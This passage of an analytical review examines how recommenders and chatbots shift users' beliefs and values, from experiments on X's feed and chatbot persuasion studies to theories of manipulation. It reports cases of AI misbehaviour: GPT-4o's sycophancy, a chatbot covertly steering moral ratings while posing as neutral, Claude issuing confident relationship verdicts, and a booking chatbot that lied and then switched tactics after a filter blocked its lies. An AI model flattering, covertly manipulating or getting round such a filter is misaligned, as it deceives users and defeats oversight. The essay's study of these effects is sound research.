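*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) draws almost the opposite lesson about user signals. It describes a recommender that learns from its users' behaviour, and argues that this feedback reflects their real preferences and so reduces the risk of gaming. In live tests, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. Real feedback does correct one kind of error, a reward model's mistaken prediction that people will like something. But Bob's feedback after his conversion would also be real, and it would favour more conspiracy theories.

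### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

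The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user ratings can favour more agreeable answers and so probably made the problem worse. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations also increased sycophancy, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so in general.

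OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users' response was positive. User ratings affected the outcome twice, first as part of the reward and then as part of the evidence for release. If people like flattery, both will favour a flattering model, so the second can't serve as a check on the first.

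This is the best-known case of user ratings contributing to such behaviour in a widely used product, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison between the update and an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. OpenAI described a model that flattered what people already felt or wanted. Fuelling someone's anger may also change the person, but OpenAI reported no measurements of users' preferences before and after.

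In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. As with clickbait, judging answers over a longer period would discourage flattery only if people came to resent it.

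## How far do recommender systems and chatbots change people?

Researchers program how simulated users change, but they have to measure change in real people, and some measures come closer to a person's values than others. Clicks and time spent on a site record behaviour. An attitude is a view of one thing, such as a political party or a war, and a moral judgment is about an act. Value priorities, such as how much success matters to someone compared with caring for others, come closest because they affect many decisions.

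*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) and *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) report experiments on the feed of X, formerly Twitter. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) and *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describe studies in which people talked to chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that people were giving up their own judgment.

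| Study | What people used | What the researchers measured | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X with or without its algorithm | Engagement, opinions on policy and current events, party loyalty, hostility between parties | About 7 weeks |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X with hostile political posts moved up or down | Engagement, warmth towards the other party, emotions | 7 days, with a survey the day after |
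| Teng and colleagues | A chatbot with instructions to shift moral ratings | Judgments of eight immoral acts | Up to 16 days after the chat |
| Rahman and colleagues | Chatbots with instructions not to take sides | Value priorities | One session of about half an hour |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude, in everyday use | Signs of distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions | Single conversations |

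### Switching an algorithm on and off

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues report that another experiment around the same election, which varied how much people saw from sources on their own political side, found no effect either.

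But taking an algorithm away from people who are used to it doesn't show how it affected them when they started. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. About three-quarters of their American participants began on the algorithmic feed and the rest on the chronological one. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

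Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and took more conservative positions. An index of their opinions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Of those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who began on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of these opinions. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarisation).

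The accounts people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organisations, and some users responded by following conservative activists. By the end, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so users who followed these activists would keep seeing their posts after turning the algorithm off. If the same thing happened on Facebook and Instagram, the 2020 experiment could have found no effect even though the algorithm had already influenced people.

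This explanation is plausible, but randomisation doesn't rule out every alternative. People who began on the chronological feed had already moved away from X's default setting, and may differ from other users in ways that make them easier or harder to influence. Any difference between them and people who began on the algorithmic feed could therefore reflect who they were as well as which way they switched. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different owners, users and content.

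It's also unclear how much the users themselves changed. If their opinions depend on regularly seeing activists' posts, unfollowing the activists might reverse the change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

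Piccardi and colleagues left X's algorithm running but changed its output. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the researchers changed the feeds.

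*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025, reports an experiment with 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign. Some participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds for a week, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. Others received extra hostile posts that matched their own politics, which raised their exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

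In the final survey, the day after the experiment ended, participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points cooler. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. This comparison describes only the size of the effects, because the study did not measure how long they last. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or around twice as large. While using the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more, but in the final survey their emotions did not differ detectably from those of the control groups.

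One week of this treatment affected hostility, although seven weeks with a different feed did not. Piccardi and colleagues argue that this is because switching to a chronological feed alters many kinds of content at once, whereas they changed only the posts that seemed most likely to cause hostility. If they are right, the null results from 2020 show that replacing the whole feed made little difference on average, but not whether particular kinds of posts affect people.

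Seeing more or fewer hostile posts made no detectable difference to how long people spent on X or how often they liked or shared posts, and hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts. So in this experiment, an algorithm that maximised engagement would have gained little by making people more hostile. It might still have made them more hostile as a side effect, because political posts attracted more engagement than non-political ones and about a third of political posts were hostile. To test Russell's claim that algorithms make people more predictable, researchers would also have to check how well a platform could predict the same person's clicks before and after.

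### A chatbot told to shift moral ratings

Teng and colleagues gave a chatbot the goal of changing people's minds. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed each of them eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the other four were controls about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

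In the conversations about the acts, the chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The researchers told it to present itself as neutral, to mainly ask questions, and never to reveal which way it was pushing. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

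| Conversation | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's moral values and that the effect grew over the next two weeks. But the ratings just after the chat and two weeks later did not differ significantly in either direction, so the growth isn't established. Whether the effect lasted at all depends on how the same ratings would have changed without the chatbot.

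### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

A rating reflects both a person's usual opinion and whatever happens to influence her at that moment. Very high ratings are more likely than others to have been raised by chance, and very low ones to have been lowered by it. So when people rate the same acts again, high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The chatbot always tried to move ratings towards the middle of the scale, so regression would look just like successful persuasion.

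The stable ratings in the neutral conversations don't rule this out, because that row averages high and low ratings together. If the high ones fell and the low ones rose, the average would hardly move. Teng and colleagues' overall measure, which divides each change by the first rating, has a similar weakness. When the chatbot was trying to persuade, they counted any move in its direction as positive, but in the control condition they counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so the two could cancel out.

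If the chatbot had no effect, but two weeks later every 3 had become a 4 and every 7 had become a 6, the measure would still show persuasion. With equal numbers of each, it would average (1/3 + 1/7)/2 = 0.24 for the persuasive conversations and (1/3 − 1/7)/2 = 0.10 for the neutral ones. The actual values after two weeks were 0.16 and 0.03.

In their supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues address the problem by splitting the control ratings into those above and below 5. Neither set changed significantly over the few minutes of a conversation, but the ratings the chatbot targeted did. This is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect.

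The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Between the end of the chat and the follow-up, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as persuasion that persisted, but the fall in the control ratings also narrowed the gap between the groups. To show how much of the effect remained, they would need to compare the groups' total change from the first rating to the last, but they report only the two stages separately. For low ratings, the second stage involved only about 20 people and showed no significant difference.

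A rough calculation shows how much regression could explain. If m is the average rating, x is a person's first rating, and r is the correlation between ratings two weeks apart, the expected second rating is

m + r(x − m).

With m at 5.58 and x at 7.48, a correlation of 0.65 gives 6.81, exactly what people urged by the chatbot to be lenient reported after two weeks. A correlation of that size would be ordinary for a single question. Regression alone would explain the rise from 3.19 to 4.67 only if the correlation were below 0.4, which makes it a less convincing explanation for that change. The shift towards strictness may therefore have lasted, while the apparent lasting shift towards leniency could be mostly or entirely an artefact.

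The experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking longer, because only the persuasive conversations gave people five more minutes to think about the act. A fairer control would be a chatbot that discussed the same act without pushing in either direction, or one that pushed high ratings higher and low ratings lower. If ratings moved away from the middle in the second case, regression to the mean could not be the reason.

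The researchers also chose acts that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. That left room for ratings to move both ways, but it meant testing opinions that people didn't hold firmly. Participants' views on punishment barely changed along with their views on immorality. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the punishment they thought appropriate did not change significantly, and when it argued for strictness, the change appeared only at the follow-up. If people had come to care less about nepotism, we might expect them to want milder punishments for it.

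Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence. This doesn't follow, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it. The researchers also suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, citing an earlier experiment in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. But their own experiment had no human persuaders, and comparing two different experiments can't show which kind of influence lasts longer.

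### Chatbots told not to take sides

Rahman and colleagues asked whether a chatbot could unintentionally affect people's priorities. Their 200 American participants advised strangers on three real dilemmas from an online forum, each of which set someone's own interests against their ties to other people. In the first, someone had to choose between a better job in another city and staying put with a partner who liked where they lived. In the second, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old planned to move out, but his family depended on his rent and his care for a younger sibling.

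Working alone, participants wrote their advice on the first dilemma. Before writing about the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or advocate any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma. Everyone then wrote about the third dilemma without AI. The researchers registered the study before running it, which left them less room to choose an analysis after seeing the results.

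After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled the people in 19 short descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They never saw the same description twice. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating, so that someone who simply gave high ratings would not seem to value everything more. They then calculated

personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10.

O stands for openness to change and E for self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power. C stands for conservation, which includes security and tradition, and T for self-transcendence, which includes concern for others. A score above zero means a person gives more weight to her own interests than to her relations with others.

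Personal focus rose more after the conversations than in the group that only read a summary, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These effects ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (d). One task later, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08 and no longer statistically significant.

Roughly a third of this convergence came from the reading group, whose scores rose by 0.11 points between the second and third dilemmas while scores in the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27. People who had talked to a chatbot did not return completely to their starting scores. But since readers' scores drifted in a similar direction, repeating the task probably explains at least some of the remaining change.

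Most of the temporary shift was in self-enhancement. Before the ratings were adjusted for each person's average, those for self-transcendence changed little, so participants came to value their own success more without reporting much less concern for others. Participants with a higher opinion of their chatbot did not shift detectably more than those with a lower opinion of it.

Rahman and colleagues cite earlier findings that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations. This might explain why three different chatbots had the same effect, but the experiment didn't vary the chatbots' values. The people who chatted also spent almost four minutes longer on the task, and five messages about someone's predicament may draw attention to what that person wants, whoever is replying. It would be useful to compare them with people who talked to another human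 or spent a few minutes writing notes alone.

It is also unclear whether the shift changed anyone's advice. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but the researchers did not score whether they recommended the more self-interested option. A shift that lasts only minutes could still matter if someone makes an important decision in that time. It can also cause errors in an assistant that learns its user's values from their conversations, because the assistant may record a priority that its own earlier messages produced.

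### Why one effect faded and the other seemed to last

Teng and colleagues found shifts two weeks later, but Rahman and colleagues found almost none after one further task. The results are compatible because the chatbots did different things and the experiments defined a lasting effect differently.

Teng's participants rated the same eight acts each time. Someone who remembered a single argument, such as that the manager's relative might have needed the job, could give the same lenient rating two weeks later without feeling any differently about nepotism in general. In Rahman's experiment, both the dilemma and the questionnaire items changed each time, so an effect could persist only if it carried over to a new situation. That design is closer to the test Bowles proposed for a lasting change of preference. A chatbot that argues for a particular verdict also gives people more to remember than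 one that asks what they think is important.

Value priorities don't always return to normal so quickly. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which a single 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had detectable effects four weeks later. Unlike this exercise, the thinking partners were not designed to change a particular value. Nobody seems to have combined the strengths of the two chatbot studies by having a chatbot argue for a value and then testing people weeks later on cases that didn't come up in the conversation.

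### What persuasion on an issue shows

Persuasion trials usually have larger samples and clearer outcomes, but they measure opinions on particular questions. Teng and colleagues cite *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), in which Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Participants' attitudes moved towards that side even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. Rahman and colleagues report that most participants in this line of research didn't notice the influence, and that an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text.

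Earlier trials had similar results. Teng and colleagues report that conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on 30 political issues when it had personal information about its opponent.

A person can change an opinion without changing their values. Imagine a woman who opposes a higher minimum wage because she thinks it would put poor people out of work. If a chatbot convinces her that few jobs would be lost, she may come to support the policy out of the same concern for the poor. In Strohmaier and Messerli's terms, her support is a derived preference. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after seeing evidence against it has likewise changed a belief about the facts.

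A change in the woman's values would be a better explanation if her views also shifted on housing, taxes and charity, which the chatbot had never discussed, and if none of her views shifted back when she learned that the chatbot's figures were wrong. Few persuasion trials are designed to test for this. Persuasion on one issue after another could also gradually change someone's values, for instance by changing whom she trusts and spends time with, but a trial about a single issue can't detect that.

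### Value judgments in real conversations

Experiments show what chatbots can do under conditions that researchers choose. To study ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from ratings and summaries of groups of similar conversations.

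The researchers consider people disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for distortion, using four levels for value judgments.

| Potential for distortion | What happens in the conversation |
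|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the user to clarify her own values and describes several points of view |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for its opinion on values but remains in charge |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks it to decide what is right, for example whether she is a good person |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgment to it, for example by saying that she trusts only its ethical guidance |

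Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, found in about one conversation in 1,300. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the greatest risk. About 8% of them had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

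In typical cases of distorted value judgment, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude confidently called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without asking what they wanted from the relationship. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and seldom disputed them.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user who regretted following the advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. The lack of such signs is weak evidence that Claude left people's values alone, because users who regret a judgment may never come back to say so, and those whose values have changed may not regret anything.

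Automated classification adds uncertainty, especially for rare events. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale it could do so and still confuse mild cases with moderate ones, or moderate with severe. If one conversation in 2,000 were truly severe, there would be 750 severe cases among 1.5 million conversations. Wrongly marking just one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe would add about 1,500 false cases, twice the number of real ones. The initial screening reduces this risk but also loses about a tenth of the conversations that matter. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

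The criteria can also miss influence that doesn't look like dependence. A thinking partner that lays out both sides and leaves the decision to the user meets the criteria for no distortion potential, but such conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. The criteria also class a user's heavy reliance on Claude's moral advice as severe, even if she would have reached the same conclusions alone.

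A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated shows how this behaviour could affect training. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Those with signs that users had acted against their values, or made judgments that did not reflect their values, received one less often than average. But users who had adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than average, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false. Over the year from late 2024, moderate and severe cases became more common in this sample, though changes in who left ratings could explain part of the increase.

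Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the answers that the reward model scored highest. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. On these artificial prompts, the reward model did not have the bias towards such answers that users' own ratings would suggest, but it also did little to favour answers that left the judgment to the user.

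## What separates acceptable influence from manipulation?

The experiments on feeds and chatbots measured how much people changed, but not whether anyone had wronged them. A good maths teacher can leave a pupil loving a subject she used to hate. Therapists and friends also change what people want, and people often thank them for it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that learns what order to set maths exercises in. The program has an incentive to change its pupils' beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't change them.

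Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, and others treat any significant change in preferences as manipulation. Both rules are simple, but they would classify the maths program as manipulative. The second would also classify a news app as manipulative if its readers changed their minds because they had learned something.

Carroll and colleagues find four elements in existing definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives help predict where manipulation will appear, but they don't define it. The maths program has an incentive to influence people and does nothing wrong. A language model can also manipulate people without any such incentive, by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it learned from.

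### Hidden means and bypassed reasoning

In this account, covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It matters because people can't agree to or resist an influence they don't notice. A clear example is the chatbot that Teng and colleagues told to appear neutral while it pushed moral ratings in one direction.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it and doesn't accept it. But suppose a companion chatbot tells a user every evening that it will be lonely if she logs off. She sees what it is doing and resents it, but stays because she feels guilty. Under these definitions, the chatbot has coerced her. Yet their paper also describes coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable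 option, and she can log off whenever she likes. "Manipulation" seems the better word, even though the chatbot hid nothing.

The covertness test can also label too much influence as manipulation. Few people know how a recommender ranks posts or how a company trained a chatbot, so almost every AI system is covert in some respect. A teacher who doesn't explain why she sets exercises in a certain order is covert too. We would have to say which facts a person needs to know, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer fits every context. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

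Another test comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice, according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022). The test works well for a recommender that draws users into a long series of videos. They lose interest in the series but keep watching because they have already put in so many hours.

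It works less well for graphic warnings about smoking, which frighten people without telling them anything new, though few would call them manipulative. It also misses some cases of manipulation. Suppose a man who doesn't want his friend to board a plane tells her about recent crashes, all of them real. She thinks about what he has said and concludes that flying is dangerous. She is reasoning normally, but from facts he selected to worry her. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to give advice did much the same when it left out the risks.

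The smoking warnings cause fear in proportion to the danger, but the crash stories do not. This suggests a better version of the test, in which we ask whether an influence leaves someone with a more or less accurate view of her situation. That helps with beliefs but is less useful for tastes, since a person who comes to love jazz hasn't become more or less accurate about anything.

### Can a trained system intend to manipulate?

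Whether the man manipulated his friend also seems to depend on why he mentioned the crashes. If he had just read about them and was making conversation, she might still stay at home, but we would call him tactless rather than manipulative. Requiring intent also excludes accidents from the definition. A system tries some actions at random while it is learning, so it may once produce a hidden and harmful message that it never repeats.

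The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator doesn't have to intend to manipulate. It is enough if he is set on getting something and reckless about how he gets it. A salesman may say whatever has worked before without thinking of it as manipulation, but his customers still have a complaint against him.

With a trained system, it is hard even to say what intent would be. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. They are not claiming that the system has a mind, and they insist that its designers remain responsible for it. They also discuss two more exact definitions:

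- Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended, roughly, if the system performed it, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better. Its own model of the world and its own utility function determine what it expected.
- Hal Ashton's most basic definition is about results. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

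In Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment, a recommender learned to polarise simulated users. Whether it intended to do so depends on how we describe the effect. It could not observe anyone's opinions, so by Ashton's definition it can't have intended to change them. But it could observe clicks, so perhaps it intended to make users click more. In that simulation a user's politics consisted entirely of how often he clicked on each kind of post, so "polarising him" and "making him click more" describe the same event.

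Both definitions also refer to what the system foresees or values, which nobody can observe directly. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning have no explicit model of the world, and if a language model has one, it is hidden in the network's parameters. The reward used in training is an unreliable guide to what a system values, because the system may never learn the behaviour that would earn the most reward. Researchers can try to interpret a system's internal workings, but it may not use the same concepts as people. If it has no separate concept of a person's preferences, its planning may not look like planning to influence that person, even when it has that effect.

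A more practical way to test whether influence is intended, based on work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, is to change the circumstances. If a system finds a new way to influence people when the old way stops working, the influence was probably intended. The booking chatbot in the experiments by Williams and colleagues switched methods once a filter blocked its lies, but only after further training. The adaptation came from the whole training process, which includes the developers' choice of reward, and it is odd to attribute intent to a training process.

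### Better or worse off than what?

When intent is hard to establish, it may be simpler to look at the result. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. By this standard, the booking chatbot harmed any user who would have found another hotel if it had told her the truth.

Organ donation is a harder case. When a country registers people as donors unless they opt out, registrations rise greatly, largely because people tend to leave defaults alone. The change can save lives, and few of the people registered are worse off in any ordinary sense. A critic could argue that bypassing people's judgment is itself a harm, but then the harm test would add nothing to the test of bypassed reasoning.

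Harm can also occur without manipulation, as when a friend gives honest advice that turns out badly. The test needs a baseline, which is as hard to choose here as it was for influence incentives. People might have become more polarised even without the system, and it isn't obvious that this outcome should be the standard. Finally, somebody has to judge what counts as better, and Bob's own judgement changed once he believed the conspiracy theories he had thought were bad for him.

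### Asking the person, before and after

One way to avoid imposing a standard is to use the person's own. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of meta-preference. Some are about what to want, such as a man's wish to be rid of his racist instincts. Others, which the paper calls preference-change preferences, are about how wants should form. The man may want to lose his prejudice by getting to know people, but object to a company removing it with subliminal messages.

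Franklin and colleagues use this distinction to separate permissible changes from manipulation, even when both lead to a preference the person wanted to have. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious methods interfere with autonomy, because someone who doesn't know what caused her preference can't correctly understand why she has it. On this account, learning and deliberate work on one's character are acceptable, but induced addiction isn't.

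This is partly circular as a definition. The paper concludes that people have strong reason to prefer methods of change that serve their interests, help them towards their goals and are not manipulative, which leaves "manipulative" undefined. The idea is more useful as a procedure. For example, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answers into account.

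Such questions might also separate Bob from Diana, whose ratings were identical to his. Asked about the change itself, Diana might well say that she wants a trainer to push her when she is tired. Bob would probably not ask anyone to feed him conspiracy theories until he believed them. But he might say that he wants to follow the evidence wherever it leads, and after his conversion he would insist that he had.

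Judging influence by a person's meta-preferences gives the wrong answer when those meta-preferences came from bad influence. Someone who grew up in a strict sect may sincerely want its leader to shape all her views, and a system that helped him do so would be following her meta-preference. Carroll and colleagues accept that respecting some meta-preferences may be unethical, and point out that platforms have a conflict of interest when users say they want to spend less time on them.

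Consulting only the wishes people would have after calm, well-informed reflection doesn't help much. Franklin and colleagues reply that trusting calm reflection is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge at emotional moments. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a man who vaguely wishes he liked opera has not authorised his music app to replace all the music he loves.

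We can also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they were influenced. A pupil who hated her first month of maths but is now glad her teacher persisted gives good evidence that the teacher did nothing wrong. But as Pettigrew notes, people can choose something knowing they will come to want it if they choose it, and approval that is certain to follow a choice can't show that the choice was right.

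Suppose a companion app spends a year persuading Marta that her friends are holding her back and that only the app understands her. She stops seeing them. When asked whether she is glad, she says yes, because her friends were holding her back. She is judging the app's influence by a belief the app gave her, and if it had persuaded her of the opposite, she would have approved of that too. Her approval is therefore not evidence in the app's favour.

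We could discount an endorsement unless the person can give reasons that would have appealed to her before the change. Marta's reasons would fail this test, since she used to enjoy her friends' company. The pupil might pass it by saying that she can now solve problems she couldn't solve before, which she always wanted to do. But this test is too strict for the changes L. A. Paul was interested in. A new parent may be unable to explain to his former self why he is glad, even though nobody has manipulated him.

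A stricter rule would require a person's approval both before and after the change. It protects Marta if someone asks her at the start and describes the change accurately. It also rules out some good changes that people can't appreciate in advance. That loss seems acceptable for a system that talks to millions of people and profits from their approval, but it would be far too great if the rule applied to a teacher or a friend.

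### Ammann's value change problem

The researcher Nora Ammann judges a value change by how it came about, not by whether the new value is good. She argues in a series of forum posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, that AI developers must avoid both causing illegitimate value changes and preventing legitimate ones.

Ammann (2023) first has to show that values change at all. In *1. Premise one*, she argues that a person can replace a value, acquire a new one or refine one they already have. Someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things may come to think that it also forbids misleading people with true statements. Ammann counts this as a real change because the person's values could have developed differently. Similarly, a child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a strong state can keep the peace. If Ammann is right, a system that influences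 the child helps determine which of these adults he becomes, rather than only helping him discover what he valued all along.

A commenter replied that people's deepest values are ones they would not want to change, and that all their other values are means to these. On this view, developers need only find and serve the deepest values. But the commenter also admitted that people confuse their deepest values with the rest, so a system often couldn't tell which kind it was changing. The commenter also counted some meta-preferences, about how other values should change, among the deepest values.

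Ammann's criterion is self-determination. A change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. In her examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts, and could give up at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender starts showing him videos about it, and within weeks he is obsessed.

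Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, although they end up with the same taste. Elsa's approval of the cult doesn't count in its favour, so the criterion avoids the problem that Marta's case raised. Ammann regards Finley's case as mixed. Finley didn't set out to love jazz, the company was pursuing its own profit, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, but nobody broke down his resistance as the cult broke down Elsa's. Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education, which will be hard cases because small children direct very little of their own upbringing.

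One reader pointed out that people take on the values of any group they join, mostly without deciding to, and that this is usually fine. The same reader tested some simpler rules and found a problem with each. If we object to anything that acts directly on the brain, we have to object to antidepressants. If we require consent, we have to deal with a patient who agrees to a drug without knowing that it will make him psychotic. And if we require people to approve each change in advance, they might still accept a series of pills that each pay a million dollars, make them 1% more like a mass murderer, and make the next pill more tempting.

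The pill is the most serious difficulty for self-determination. The person who takes it knows what it does, chooses every step and could stop after any step, yet he becomes someone he would once have dreaded becoming. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's warning about drift applies here. Being able to stop protects a person little if each step weakens the wish to stop. To have control, a person therefore also has to check occasionally where the whole series of steps is leading, and judge it by standards she held before it began.

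Another reader argued that some changes are acceptable even though nobody can halt them, as long as both the person today and a wiser version of her would approve. The reader compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument, but replied that we don't know what the wiser version would say, or even whether there is only one. She accepts that her criterion will sometimes forbid good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. But she thinks giving up the criterion would risk much worse.

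### Causing bad changes and preventing good ones

Ammann uses the idea of a predictor that influences what it predicts to explain how AI could cause illegitimate change. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she describes an assistant that has to guess what its user wants. The assistant could guess right more often by narrowing that person's tastes until every request is for a burger and fries. Much like Russell, Ammann argues that firms gain from making people predictable.

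A comment on the post challenges this explanation, arguing that systems don't always gain by making people predictable. Clickbait, for example, can get a click now but make the reader harder to predict later. The commenter also separates side effects from influence that a system's objective rewards. If everyone watches the same popular videos, that may be a side effect, like the changes television made to people's habits. The greater worry is a system that plans over many steps and learns that changing its users helps it meet its objective.

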